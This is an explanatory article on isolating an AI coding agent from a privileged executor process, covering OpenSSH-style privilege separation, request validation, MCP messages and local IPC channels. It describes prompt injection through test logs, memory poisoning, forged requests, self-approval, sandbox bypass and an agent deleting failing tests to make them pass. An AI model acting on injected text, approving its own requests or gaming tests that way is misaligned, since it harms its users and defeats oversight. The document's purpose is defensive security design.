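# Client-server separation of an AI agent from the executor of its actions: channels, authentication and request validation

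## What does it mean to separate an AI agent from the program that carries out its actions?

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and some context, and the model answers with text. That text can include a tool call, which specifies an operation, such as editing a file or running a command, and its arguments. The program then performs the operation, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model only produces text, so ordinary software has to carry out the operation. Client-server separation is a decision about where that software runs and what rights it has.

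The design splits the agent into two programs. The *agent process* runs the model's loop and can only send *requests*, each a message asking for one named operation with given arguments. The *executor* holds the rights needed to act and decides whether to carry out each request. In networking terms, the agent process is the client and the executor is the server, though both can run on one machine. The two are separated by a *trust boundary*, where data passes from a less trusted component to a more trusted one, and the executor has to check everything that crosses it.

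A process is a running program with its own region of memory, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps other processes out of that region. A privilege is a right to do something the kernel controls, such as reading a file or opening a network connection. On Unix-like systems, a process gets most of its privileges from the user account it runs under. When the process tries to open a file, the kernel checks that account, regardless of whether a person or a language model decided to open the file.

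### One process or two

Suppose an assistant repairs the failing tests of a web shop whose project is in the directory `/srv/shop`. It has only the permissions the job requires: it may edit files in that directory, run the test command `make test`, and push its commits to the `fix-tests` branch of the project's repository.

In the single-process design, a developer starts the assistant from a terminal, and it runs under the developer's account. It can edit `/srv/shop`, but it can also read the developer's private keys, delete every other project on the disk and push to any branch the developer can push to. If the model emits a tool call to read a private key, the kernel allows the read because the process is running under the account that owns the file. Any restraint has to come from the agent's own code or from the model.

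Some well-known personal agents work this way. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw and Nanobot, which people install on their own machines, as complete programs that run with the full rights of whoever launches them. Every part of the program has those rights, including the code that builds the prompt, parses the model's reply, loads add-ons and writes the log. There is "no internal privilege boundary" to contain a fault in any one part.

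With two processes, the assistant's loop runs under its own account, say `agent`, which cannot write to `/srv/shop` and has no credential for the repository. The executor runs under a second account that can do both. A policy file, which only an administrator can change, lists the permitted operations. To fix a test, the agent process sends a request to replace some lines in a file. The executor checks that the file is inside `/srv/shop`, writes the change and returns the outcome. A request to read the developer's private key fails because the policy contains no such operation. If the agent process tries to open the key itself, the kernel denies access because the `agent` account lacks permission to open the file.

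This is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should run with no more privilege than the job needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among its design principles. The principle also applies to the executor. The shop's executor should not run as the superuser, the Unix account that passes nearly every permission check, and its own account should have access to only one project and one repository.

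However, the assistant's permissions are wider than they look, because `make test` runs code that the assistant has just edited. Being allowed to edit and test the code is therefore close to being allowed to run any program the assistant writes, under whatever account the tests use. Separation does not remove this problem, but it does let the administrator choose that account.

### What the executor should expect from the agent

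*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses a threat model close to the strictest possible. It treats the agent process as fully untrusted and requires the design to hold even if the model's safety training has failed completely. For the web shop, this means that the agent process could send the executor any bytes at all, including malformed messages, well-formed messages with false content, the same request a thousand times, or requests in an order that no honest agent would use. An agent can't gain trust by delegating work to other agents, because Fokou gives every child agent the same untrusted status as its parent.

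The trusted components are the executor, the kernel and the policy file. Fokou likewise trusts the engine process, his equivalent of the executor, and assumes that an attacker cannot alter its compiled program, run code on the host outside the agent system or tamper with the software delivery pipeline. These are large assumptions, because an exploitable bug in the executor or a policy file that the `agent` account can write to makes the whole arrangement ineffective.

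A *compromised agent* is an agent process whose requests no longer serve its user. An agent can become compromised in three ways. The best known is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. For the shop assistant, that text could be a line in a test log or in a library's documentation. Fokou also lists false instructions that an attacker plants in an agent's stored memory, which take effect in a later session, and long conversations that gradually shift the model's behaviour.

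The model can also misbehave without being attacked. An assistant told to make the tests pass may delete the ones that fail. Fokou cites Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems, as observing that a system with overly broad permissions or unclear limits can work as designed and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve.

Last, the software around the model can have a flaw, so an attacker may not need to persuade the model to do anything. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loader that runs an add-on's setup step before the permission check. The check comes too late even if the add-on is harmless and the model behaves correctly.

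The executor receives only a request, so it cannot distinguish these cases, and a defence at this point does not depend on a correct diagnosis. Fokou goes further and claims that no mechanism working at the level of language, including training, can make an agent safe. This claim is stronger than the design requires. Training that makes a model harder to fool is useful because it reduces how often a bad request reaches the executor. The second process is there to limit the damage when that training fails, which the training itself does not do.

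### Why a check inside the agent is weaker

The prompt is the weakest place for a rule. An instruction such as "never touch files outside `/srv/shop`" reaches the model by the same route as the hostile line in the test log, and, as Fokou points out, the model has no built-in way to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. A check in the agent's code is better because persuasive text can't change the result of a path comparison. But the check shares its memory with everything else in the process. An attacker who gets code running anywhere in that process can skip the check, overwrite the list of permitted paths, or call the kernel directly, because the process itself has the necessary rights.

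Moving the check into a second process puts it in separate memory, but the executor also needs its own account. If both processes run under the developer's account, the agent process can still rewrite the policy file or replace the executor's program on disk. It may also be able to attach to the running executor as a debugger would. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) lists attaching to another process among the things an attacker inside an unprivileged process would try. Its defense is a separate user ID, the number the kernel uses to tell accounts apart.

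The requirements behind this separation are more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about malicious users, who are allowed to log in and run programs but use those programs to attack the system. A compromised agent poses much the same threat. The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. It described the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. The shop assistant's row would be nearly empty, with "edit" under `/srv/shop`, "run" under the test command and "push" under the branch.

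Anderson made three demands on any mechanism that implements the idea, and he gave a reason for each.

- It must be tamperproof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts mean nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs gets around the check, those programs have become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

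He then compared the GCOS III operating system, running on a Honeywell computer, with the list. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always apply. The operating system was also far too large for anyone to verify as a monitor itself, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

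A permission check inside a single-process agent has the same problem. Either the check is a small function, surrounded by code that has the same rights and need not call it, or the whole agent counts as the monitor. For OpenClaw, that monitor would be a repository that held 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in June 2026, by Zhang and colleagues' count. A separate executor could pass under two conditions. The `agent` account must have no write access of its own to `/srv/shop` and no repository credential, because otherwise the agent could bypass the executor, which would then fail the second demand. The builders must also avoid adding operations to the executor, since each one makes it harder to verify.

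The current US catalogue of security requirements still includes a control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, that requires a reference monitor in nearly Anderson's own terms, although the page marks it as not applicable to the low, moderate or high baseline. Anderson noted that the concept assumes the system has positively identified every user at all times and that nobody can interfere with communications between users and the system. An executor therefore needs a way to identify the process making a request and a channel that other programs cannot get into. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, traced the concept to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning on capabilities, which are unforgeable references that name an object and grant stated rights to it.

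### OpenSSH as the precedent

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to remote Unix machines. Its server is exposed to the open network, but it also needs superuser rights to check passwords, prove the machine's identity with a secret key and start sessions for other users. Before 2002, a bug in the wrong part of the server could therefore give a stranger control of the whole machine. Provos and colleagues divided the server so that each connection has a privileged process, called the monitor, and an unprivileged child process. The child handles all the network traffic. It switches to an otherwise unused user ID and confines itself to an empty directory in which it cannot create anything. For the few steps that need privilege, it must send a request to the monitor over a private channel.

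The requests the child may make depend on the stage of the login. At the start, it may request only a signature and the numbers needed for a key exchange. After the key exchange, it may only ask whether a given user name is allowed to log in, and after that, requests to check a password or a key become valid. If the child makes a request out of turn, the monitor shuts down. The monitor signs data on request but never gives the child the server's private key, so an attacker who takes over the child may obtain a signature but not the key.

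The child does need to hold some things. After the user logs in, the session needs a terminal device that only the superuser can create, so the monitor opens it and passes the open file to the child over the channel. The open file is a capability in Anderson's sense.

A quarter of OpenSSH's own code still ran with privilege. Including the cryptography and compression libraries, the share was 32.3%, or 8,391 of roughly 26,000 lines. The monitor itself was 900 lines. Provos and colleagues infer that about two thirds of future bugs would not lead to extra privilege. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It assumes that bugs are spread evenly over the code, which there is little reason to believe.

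Their case-by-case evidence is better. They examined five security holes in OpenSSH and its libraries and found that the split would have kept the attacker from gaining superuser rights each time. One of the five was in the compression library zlib, so an audit of OpenSSH's own source could not have found it. Some of the holes were discovered only after they had built the split, so they could not have designed it with those holes in mind. They were judging their own design, but the public advisory on one of the worst holes also listed privilege separation as a remedy.

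Provos and colleagues added the feature to OpenSSH by changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and writing some 3,000 new ones. Logins took no measurably longer. Slashdot's *OpenSSH Gets Even More Suspicious* (2002) covered the release that turned the feature on by default.

Provos and colleagues also note that, despite the split, an attacker inside the child process can still open local network connections, use up memory and processor time, and send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of triggering a bug. They want the interface between the two processes to be small and carefully audited because of that last risk.

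Fokou bases his design directly on OpenSSH, with the model's loop in place of the child process. But the SSH monitor mostly returns information, such as a signature or whether a password is correct. A coding assistant requests actions that change things outside it, and the requests that make it useful are also the dangerous ones. The SSH protocol also fixes in advance which request may follow which, whereas an assistant decides the order of its steps as it works. An executor for the web shop can use the same structure as the monitor, but it has far more to judge in each request. If it judges badly, it becomes a *confused deputy*, a privileged program that uses its own authority for a caller that lacks it.

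### What follows when every component has full rights

OpenClaw's published security advisories give an idea of what goes wrong without a boundary. Zhang and colleagues fetched all 602 that appeared between 31 January and 15 May 2026, which is between five and six a day. They kept the 446 for which they could recover the vulnerable source code. Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. (The totals deserve a little caution, since an appendix gives only 365 advisories with a traceable fix, and that does not square with 446.)

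The most common label was authorization bypass, with 77 advisories, in which someone could do something they had no right to do. Path traversal, in which a file path leads out of the permitted directory, accounted for 31, and command injection, in which data ends up as part of a shell command, for 30. Zhang and colleagues describe these as ordinary software faults that differ here because of the authority behind them. When a program already has access to the shell, the file system and the user's stored passwords, one missing check gives untrusted input a direct path to a privileged action.

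The study sorts the weaknesses into five classes, according to where untrusted data reaches something powerful. The right-hand column below is an inference from the two-process design and does not come from the study.

| Class of weakness | What goes wrong | Where the code would sit after a split |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the prompt or the agent's memory as if it were a trusted instruction | Agent process |
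| Tool and skill execution | Model output steers a file path, a shell command or the loading of an add-on | Executor for paths and commands; add-ons may stay with the agent process |
| Permission and isolation | An operation reaches further into the machine than it should | Executor and kernel |
| Network and communication | The program fetches an address of an attacker's choosing, or writes secrets into a log | Whichever process has the network access or the secret |
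| Authentication and authorization | A caller gets an operation without any right to it | Executor |

Only prompt handling falls wholly on the agent's side. A flaw there still compromises the agent, but the agent can then only request actions from the executor. The other classes of flaw fall partly or wholly on the executor's side, where they are as dangerous as they were without the split. Zhang and colleagues don't count advisories per class, so their data can't be used to work out what share of the 446 advisories a split would have contained. They studied only the disclosed flaws of one agent and did not test a separated design.

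The obvious alternative is to look harder for bugs, which the same study tested with two widely used code scanners, Semgrep Pro and CodeQL. Together they flagged 31.3% of the 217 advisories that Zhang and colleagues had held back for testing. With rules written specially for agents, Semgrep reached 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%. These figures are generous, since any warning in a file that the eventual fix touched counted as a hit. On the live code, the special rules produced thousands of warnings, and a single reviewer who checked 50 of them found 6 to be genuine. The scanners also did badly where security depends on intent; for example, the text of an incomplete blocklist doesn't show what its author forgot.

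Anderson had a similar complaint about the teams that the military of his day hired to break into its computers. They found flaws every time, but fixing those flaws gave no assurance that there were no others. Separating the agent from the executor means accepting that the agent process will have bugs nobody has found. It takes the prompt builder and the reply parser out of the trusted part of the system. The executor's main work is then to check who may do what, which is where OpenClaw failed most often.

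## How is a request built, sent, decided and answered?

One of the web shop's tests fails because the shopping cart returns a total with too many decimal places. The model proposes to change line 42 of `src/cart.py`, a file inside `/srv/shop`. Before the edit can be made, the agent process and the executor must be running and connected, the model must have a list of the operations it can propose, and the executor must accept the edit.

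### Start-up and the list of operations

OpenParallax is an agent program that follows Fokou's design. Its *Architecture Overview* describes a process manager that starts the engine, which is the executor. The engine then starts the agent process as its child in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a program can reach. OpenParallax gives each new agent process a new random token to authenticate with. When the agent process connects, it reports the result of a test of its own sandbox, and the engine shuts it down if the test failed. A program's report on its own sandbox is generally weak evidence, but this one arrives before the model has read any outside text.

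The sandbox's restrictions depend on the platform. OpenParallax's *Structural Isolation* claims that even a fully compromised agent can only propose tool calls. However, the same page lists no file or network restriction on Windows, and on a kernel without sandbox support, the agent process starts anyway and logs the lack of sandboxing. In those cases, the claim holds only if the agent process runs under an account with few rights.

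The shop's version can be simpler. The operating system starts the executor at boot under its own account, and the assistant connects later under the `agent` account. The two programs agree on a version of the message format. The executor then opens a session, a record that groups the requests for one task. It returns the session's identifier and a list of three operations: `edit_file`, `run_tests` and `push`. Each entry has a description for the model and a schema that gives the name and type of every argument. The agent process adds the list to the model's context.

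The list helps the model choose an operation, but it does not restrict a compromised agent, which can send any operation name. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a program between agents and cloud infrastructure. In the article's code, the policy blocks undeclared actions by refusing every operation name except `apply_infra`, although the article attributes this protection to the published list.

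### The request and the reply

The agent process turns the model's tool call into a message. The example below uses JSON, a text format made of named fields. The field names are illustrative.

```json
{
  "id": 17,
  "session": "s-4f2a",
  "operation": "edit_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "src/cart.py",
    "first_line": 42,
    "last_line": 42,
    "new_text": "    return round(total, 2)\n"
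  },
  "deadline_ms": 5000
}
```

- `id` is a number that the agent process chooses so that it can match the reply to the request. Two unanswered requests must not share one.
- `session` identifies the task. The agent process can write any value here, so the executor has to look up whether this caller owns that session.
- `operation` is one name from the list.
- `arguments` holds values of declared types: text for the path and the new line, whole numbers for the line range. Some systems also accept an entire shell command as one string. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) has a channel for each form. With a command string, the executor must first work out what a shell would make of it. With typed arguments, it already knows which value is the path.
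- `deadline_ms` is how long the agent process will wait, here five seconds. The executor may apply a shorter limit of its own, but never a longer one. If no reply arrives in time, the agent process can't conclude that nothing happened, since the edit may have gone through just before the deadline.

If all goes well, the executor replies:

```json
{
  "id": 17,
  "decision": "allow",
  "status": "done",
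  "result": { "lines_changed": 1 },
  "receipt": "log-000381"
}
```

`decision` and `status` are separate because an allowed operation can still fail, for example when the disk is full. `result` is for the model. `receipt` is the number of the matching entry in the executor's log.

### What the executor must fill in itself

The request has no field for the caller's name, the time or whether anyone approved the edit. A compromised agent would fill such fields with whatever values would get the request accepted, so the executor has to determine these facts itself.

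| Fact | Where the executor gets it | What a false value in the request could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The connection, or a credential it has verified | Borrow another user's permissions |
| Current time | Its own clock | Get around a rule about working hours |
| Project directory | The policy file | Make `src/cart.py` point into another project |
| Risk level and approval | The policy file and its own records | Skip the question to a person |
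| Contents or hash of a file | The file itself | Pass off one file as another |

(A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents.)

InfoQ's gateway takes the caller's identity from a verified credential and the time from its own clock, which matters because its policy allows changes only during working hours. The article's text gives those hours in UTC but its code uses New York time, so a trustworthy clock is not enough on its own. The gateway handles the plan to be applied less carefully. According to the article, it computes the plan's hash, but the printed code copies the hash from the agent's arguments, so an agent could send the hash of a registered plan with the path of a different one. The code also takes the target environment from the arguments, so a bot with no rights in production could label a production change "staging". InfoQ presents the code as a demonstration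 and concedes that nothing ties the hash to what finally runs.

### Allow, deny or ask

The executor checks that the message is well formed, that the caller may use this session and this operation, and that the path lies inside `/srv/shop`. The edit passes, so the executor allows it.

If the path had led elsewhere, the executor would have denied the request, changed nothing and returned an error. How much the error should reveal is a judgement call. A reason such as "path outside project" lets an honest agent correct its request, but a very detailed one would help a compromised agent work out the policy. Naming only the argument that failed is a sensible middle course.

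The third option is to ask a person. Suppose the shop's policy allows a `push` only after the developer confirms it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a person has to approve such a request on the spot. If nobody answers before the request expires, the system closes it as rejected without attributing the rejection to anyone. If there is no channel for approval, the system's sandbox layer refuses the request. For high-risk changes, InfoQ's article suggests a slower route in which the gateway returns a "pending" status and the agent tries again once somebody has issued a signed approval through a system such as Slack or Jira.

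Either way, the person's answer has to reach the executor through a channel that the agent process can't write to, or a compromised agent could approve its own requests.

### Execution, the record and the result

The executor should write a log entry before it acts, make the edit under its own account, and then add the outcome to the entry, so that a crash halfway through still leaves a record. *Separation of Duties* keeps its log, policy file, decision component and auditor outside the area the agent can write to, which prevents the agent from altering the record of its actions. Likewise, the shop's agent process may quote a receipt number, but it cannot create the log entry that the number refers to.

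Long operations need a different reply. InfoQ's gateway queues an approved change and immediately returns "accepted" with a job number, and a separate worker makes the change later. "Accepted" therefore means only that the job is waiting, and an assistant would be wrong to tell its user that the change is live.

Finally, the agent process adds the result to the model's context and calls the model again. The result may contain a prompt injection, such as the hostile line in the test log. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* advises treating tool output as an attack surface even when the tool is trustworthy. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, and its desktop assistant for general office work, Claude Cowork, send tool calls through proxies that can inspect the results before the model reads them.

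### The same request in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. AI applications use it to call tools offered by separate servers. It defines three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that coordinates the model and the user's permissions, and it creates one client for each server it uses. For the shop, the host and its client together make up the agent process, and the executor is a server.

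The client sends `tools/list` to get the available tools and `tools/call` to use one. The cart edit would look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "edit_file",
    "arguments": {
      "path": "src/cart.py",
      "first_line": 42,
      "last_line": 42,
      "new_text": "    return round(total, 2)\n"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
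      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first field identifies JSON-RPC, the general message format that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses. `name` is the operation, and `_meta` contains the protocol version and the optional features the client supports. The client may add its own name and version there, but MCP's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify these and that nobody should base security decisions on them. The message has no deadline field. A client that no longer needs an answer sends a cancellation, and the server should stop work as soon as practical.

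MCP places trust differently from the shop's design. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the host as the point where policy is enforced. For example, the host intercepts a request to delete a file and gets approval before passing it on. This protects the user from a bad proposal by the model, but not from a compromised host process, which the shop's executor has to assume is possible. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also requires servers to validate every input, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. An MCP server can therefore act as an executor, provided it makes its own decision regardless of what the host has approved.

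### What changed on 28 July 2026

In the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), each client set up one session with its server, and the server could keep information between requests. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and the protocol's session identifier, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, and a server must not infer anything from earlier requests on the same connection. The purpose was to make servers easier to scale, since any request can now go to any running copy of a server, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

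A server that needs memory across calls returns a *handle*, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The `session` field in the first example would then move into `arguments`. If the server authenticates its callers, the handle is "a name, not a capability", in the wording of the Model Context Protocol, so the server must check the caller's rights to it on every call. If the server doesn't authenticate callers, anyone who holds the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and expire soon.

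This affects designs that copy OpenSSH, whose monitor accepts different requests at different stages of a login. The shop's executor can still refuse `push` until the tests have passed, as long as it stores the test result itself under the task's handle. It can't hide `push` from the list until then, because the list may depend on the caller's authorization but not on earlier requests over the connection.

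The revision also changed how servers ask the user questions. Previously, a server could send its own request to the client in the middle of a call. Now it ends the call with the result type `input_required`, and the client repeats the call under a new `id` with the answers attached. The server can include a block of saved state for the client to return. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to treat that block as attacker-controlled and to protect it against tampering if it affects authorization.

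However, the user's answer also comes back through the client, so a compromised agent process could write "accept" without showing the question to anyone. The mechanism is suitable for requesting missing details, such as a commit message, but for approvals the shop's executor should contact the developer directly.

### When the server is the side that thinks

Some systems use the names "client" and "server" the other way round. In Microsoft's UFO agent system, described in *Server-Client Architecture*, the server runs the model and the client carries out commands on a device. The names follow the network connection, because each device's client connects to a central server and registers with it. One server can direct many devices. The server sends a command with a `request_id`, and the client returns the result with the same ID.

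As Microsoft describes it, UFO's client parses a command, picks a tool and runs it, with no step at which it could refuse. Microsoft lists safer execution among the benefits of the split, but a client that carries out every command offers little protection against a compromised server. UFO's client would need its own policy to match the shop's design.

### Four ways to lay out the two programs

Whoever starts a process usually chooses which program it runs, with what settings and under which account. The layout therefore determines how much control a compromised agent has over its executor.

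| Layout | Who starts whom | Who can replace whom |
|---|---|---|
| Executor as child process | The agent process starts the executor | The agent process can stop the executor or start another program in its place |
| Long-running local service | The operating system starts the executor; the assistant starts separately | An administrator can replace either; the agent process can't replace the executor |
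| Gateway in front of many tools | Operators start the gateway and its workers | Operators can swap the tools behind the gateway without changing the agent |
| Remote service | The provider starts the service | The provider can change the service at any time |

In MCP's standard local arrangement, described in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a child process, shuts it down and restarts it after a crash. This makes it convenient to add tools, but a child process normally runs under its parent's account and so has no rights that the agent process lacks. Unix can run an installed program under its own account regardless of who starts it, but the agent process would still control when it starts and with what arguments. OpenParallax avoids the problem by making the agent process the child. An existing MCP server can also run as a service without changing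 its message format, because MCP allows the same format over other local channels.

A long-running service fits the shop best. The `agent` account has no permission to stop the executor or change its program file, and the operating system can restart the executor if it crashes.

With a gateway, one policy covers many tools. In InfoQ's example, a short-lived worker creates a separate workspace for each job and deletes it afterwards, even if the job fails. The gateway also concentrates authority, so a flaw in it can expose every tool behind it. Under MCP's July revision, HTTP requests also carry the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway can authorize them without reading the body. This creates a subtler risk, because such a gateway depends on the server to reject any request whose header and body disagree. The specification defines an error for that mismatch.

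Neither the agent nor the user controls a remote service. Anthropic points out that people can read a local tool's code and pin its version, whereas a remote tool can change after they have approved it, and recommends trying unreviewed tools on fake data first. But a remote service can also provide a useful second check on requests. The shop's repository host, for example, could refuse pushes to any branch except `fix-tests`, even if the executor wrongly allowed them.

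### Where the agent's loop sits

The sandbox can contain the agent's loop, the code the agent runs, or both. Anthropic has changed where the loop runs in Claude Cowork. The first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The virtual machine could access the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder, but nothing else on the host, the user's actual computer. Passwords and keys stayed in the host's keychain.

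Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary user, and no outside process had the authority to grant it an exception. This was a strong security property, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond and help with debugging when the virtual machine fails.

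Anthropic describes the security impact as minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. This is persuasive for a model that follows injected instructions and writes harmful code, but less so for a flaw in the loop's own software, which an attacker would now exploit on the host rather than inside the virtual machine. Anthropic gives no measurements and doesn't say how it limits the loop process. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some of them need to work with programs there. The virtual machine doesn't contain what those servers do, so administrators have to decide which servers to allow.

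In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user clicking "allow" can cause this process to run a command without the sandbox. Users approved about 93% of permission prompts, so approval by tired users is a realistic worry.

Other products divide the parts differently. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a setup where OpenAI hosts the loop and commands run in an environment the customer selects, such as a container or a laptop. NVIDIA's OpenShell runtime runs the agent inside a sandbox and enforces policy outside the agent process.

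The shop needs to confine both the loop and the code the agent runs. The loop stays under the `agent` account, and the tests should run in a separate sandbox because they execute the assistant's own edits. The executor must run outside both, and its policy should contain no operation for running a command without the sandbox, so that neither a compromised agent nor a developer who approves a request without reading it can use one.

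## Which local channel should carry the requests?

The shop's `edit_file` request has to get from a process running under the `agent` account to one running under the executor's. Operating systems offer several ways for two programs on one machine to exchange data, known together as inter-process communication (IPC). Lewczak's *Inter-process Communication Vulnerability* lists the usual channels for a low-privilege program that needs a privileged service: named pipes on Windows, Unix domain sockets on Unix-like systems, and Mach ports or XPC on macOS. Many AI tools instead use HTTP on the machine's own network address.

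Any of these can carry a few hundred bytes of JSON, but they differ in who else can use them. A program unrelated to the shop might connect to the executor and send requests. A false executor might also listen at the address where the agent process expects the real one. The agent process would then send it the text of its edits and any credential it uses to connect. The false executor's replies would go straight into the model's context, where they could carry a prompt injection. This second risk is easy to overlook because the agent process is the untrusted side.

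### Inherited pipes and socket pairs

A pipe is a one-way stream of bytes between two processes. An anonymous pipe has no name or address. The process that creates it receives both ends, starts a child process and leaves one end with the child. Two-way communication takes two pipes, which programs usually attach to standard input and standard output, the streams a program has from the moment it starts. A socket pair replaces both pipes with a single two-way connection.

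*Man-in-the-Machine* (Bui, Rao et al., 2018) examined how desktop software uses IPC on Windows, macOS and Linux, and classes anonymous pipes and socket pairs as safe. One process creates both ends at the same time, so an untrusted process has nothing to connect to and can't get in between. However, the two programs have to be related, typically as parent and child.

In stdio, the standard local transport of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each message takes up one line. The server may not write anything but these messages to its standard output, so a forgotten debugging print can break the connection. Log messages belong on a separate stream, standard error.

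Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends stdio for local servers because it limits access to just the client. However, the client starts the server, so both normally run under the same account. A compromised agent could therefore make an edit itself without sending the server a request. The same document advises clients to warn users that these servers run with the client's privileges.

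An inherited channel can separate privileges if the more privileged side does the launching. A launcher creates a socket pair, starts the two programs under different accounts and gives each of them one end. OpenSSH's monitor and OpenParallax's engine both start the untrusted process themselves. The builders of such a system need to take care of two things:

- Any command that the agent process runs may inherit the open channel and send requests over it. To prevent this, the agent program has to mark its end to close whenever it starts another program.
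- The executor has to remember which process it gave the other end to. According to *unix(7)*, the Linux manual page on local sockets, the kernel can report the account behind a socket pair, but it reports the account that was in force when the pair was created. That would be the launcher's account.

Crashes are also harder to handle, because the channel stops working when either program crashes, and the launcher has to create a new pair and hand out the ends again.

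### Unix domain sockets

A Unix domain socket lets unrelated programs on one machine connect to each other. The server usually creates it under a path in the file system, such as `/run/shop-executor/requests.sock`, and clients connect to that path. The file provides only a name and permissions, and the messages are never written to disk.

On Linux, a client needs write permission on the socket file and permission to enter its directory before it can connect. A new socket file has every permission except those removed by the server's umask, a per-process setting that withholds permissions from new files. If the umask is too permissive, the server creates a socket that any account can connect to. Restricting access to the directory is safer because the limit applies from the moment the socket appears.

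The directory also matters because, if the `agent` account could write to it, a compromised agent could delete the socket file and create its own in the same place. Any other client of the executor would then connect to the agent's socket.

*unix(7)* notes that the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems does not define the effect of permissions on a socket file, and that some systems, such as older BSDs, ignore them. A portable executor therefore should not rely on these permissions alone. It can also use the kernel to identify the account at the other end of the connection.

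An executor should use a socket with a file path rather than an *abstract* name, a Linux option that has no file behind it. Abstract names are convenient because they disappear when the last program closes the socket, whereas a server has to delete an old socket file before it can create a new one. But file permissions don't apply to abstract sockets, so any account can connect. Abstract names also belong to the network namespace, the kernel feature that gives a container its own view of the network, so a container that shares the host's network can reach the host's abstract sockets.

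A stream socket delivers bytes without marking where a message ends, so the two programs need a convention, such as MCP's one message per line. Linux also offers a "sequenced packet" socket type that preserves message boundaries, so the executor has slightly less parsing code that could contain bugs. Unix domain sockets can carry open files as well as data, and OpenSSH's monitor uses this to give its child process a terminal.

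Containers on one machine share its kernel, so an administrator can make the socket available inside a container by mounting the socket's directory there. Mounting the directory is better than mounting the socket file, because the executor creates a new file when it restarts and the container would still have the old one. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it needs a different channel.

### Windows named pipes

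Windows named pipes are more like Unix domain sockets than anonymous pipes. A server creates a pipe with a name such as `\\.\pipe\shop-executor`, and clients open it by that name. An access list attached to the pipe determines who may open it.

Microsoft's *Named Pipe Security and Access Rights* lists the default permissions for a named pipe. The system account, administrators and the pipe's creator get full control, while everyone else, including anonymous users, can read. These defaults are wrong for the shop because the `agent` account couldn't write a request, and every other account could open the pipe for reading. A builder whose client can't connect may be tempted to give everyone full access.

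Bui and colleagues found that the database server MySQL gave all users full access to its Windows pipe by default, so another user of the machine could place a process between the server and its clients and then read or change their queries. The developers kept this setting in version 8.0.14 to avoid breaking third-party connectors and deprecated it in 8.0.15. They later changed the default from everyone to no one, according to MySQL's *WL#12671*.

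The executor's access control list should let the `agent` account read and write data and nothing more. Windows's general write permission is too broad because it also lets an account create further instances of the pipe, and so pose as the server.

Any process, including one in a guest's session, can also create a pipe with a name that is not yet in use. A server can guard against this by setting a flag that makes creation fail if the name already exists. Keybase, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, used the flag and had a sensible access list, but Bui and colleagues still found an attack. Another user could start a modified copy of Keybase's background service before the real one. The real service then failed silently, and the victim would sign in to the fake one.

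The flag had kept the real service from joining another program's pipe, but nothing had protected the client. Windows lets each end look up the other's process and login session, and Bui and colleagues stress that both ends should check. An executor that starts at boot, before anyone logs in, leaves less time for another program to claim its pipe name. If the name is already taken, the executor should raise an alarm.

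Named pipes also work between machines. According to Microsoft's *Pipe Names*, a pipe's name can begin with the name of a remote computer. An executor meant to be local has to refuse remote clients explicitly.

### XPC, virtual-machine sockets and shared memory

XPC is Apple's framework for passing messages between an app and its helper services, built on the ports of macOS's Mach kernel. The system program `launchd` starts the services and registers their names, which makes it hard for an ordinary program to claim one later. Bui and colleagues note that Mach-based channels belong to a login session, so one user's process can't reach into another user's session. The shop's executor wouldn't get this protection because it runs under its own account as a system-wide service, which `launchd` makes available to every session. The executor would have to check each caller's account or code signature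 itself.

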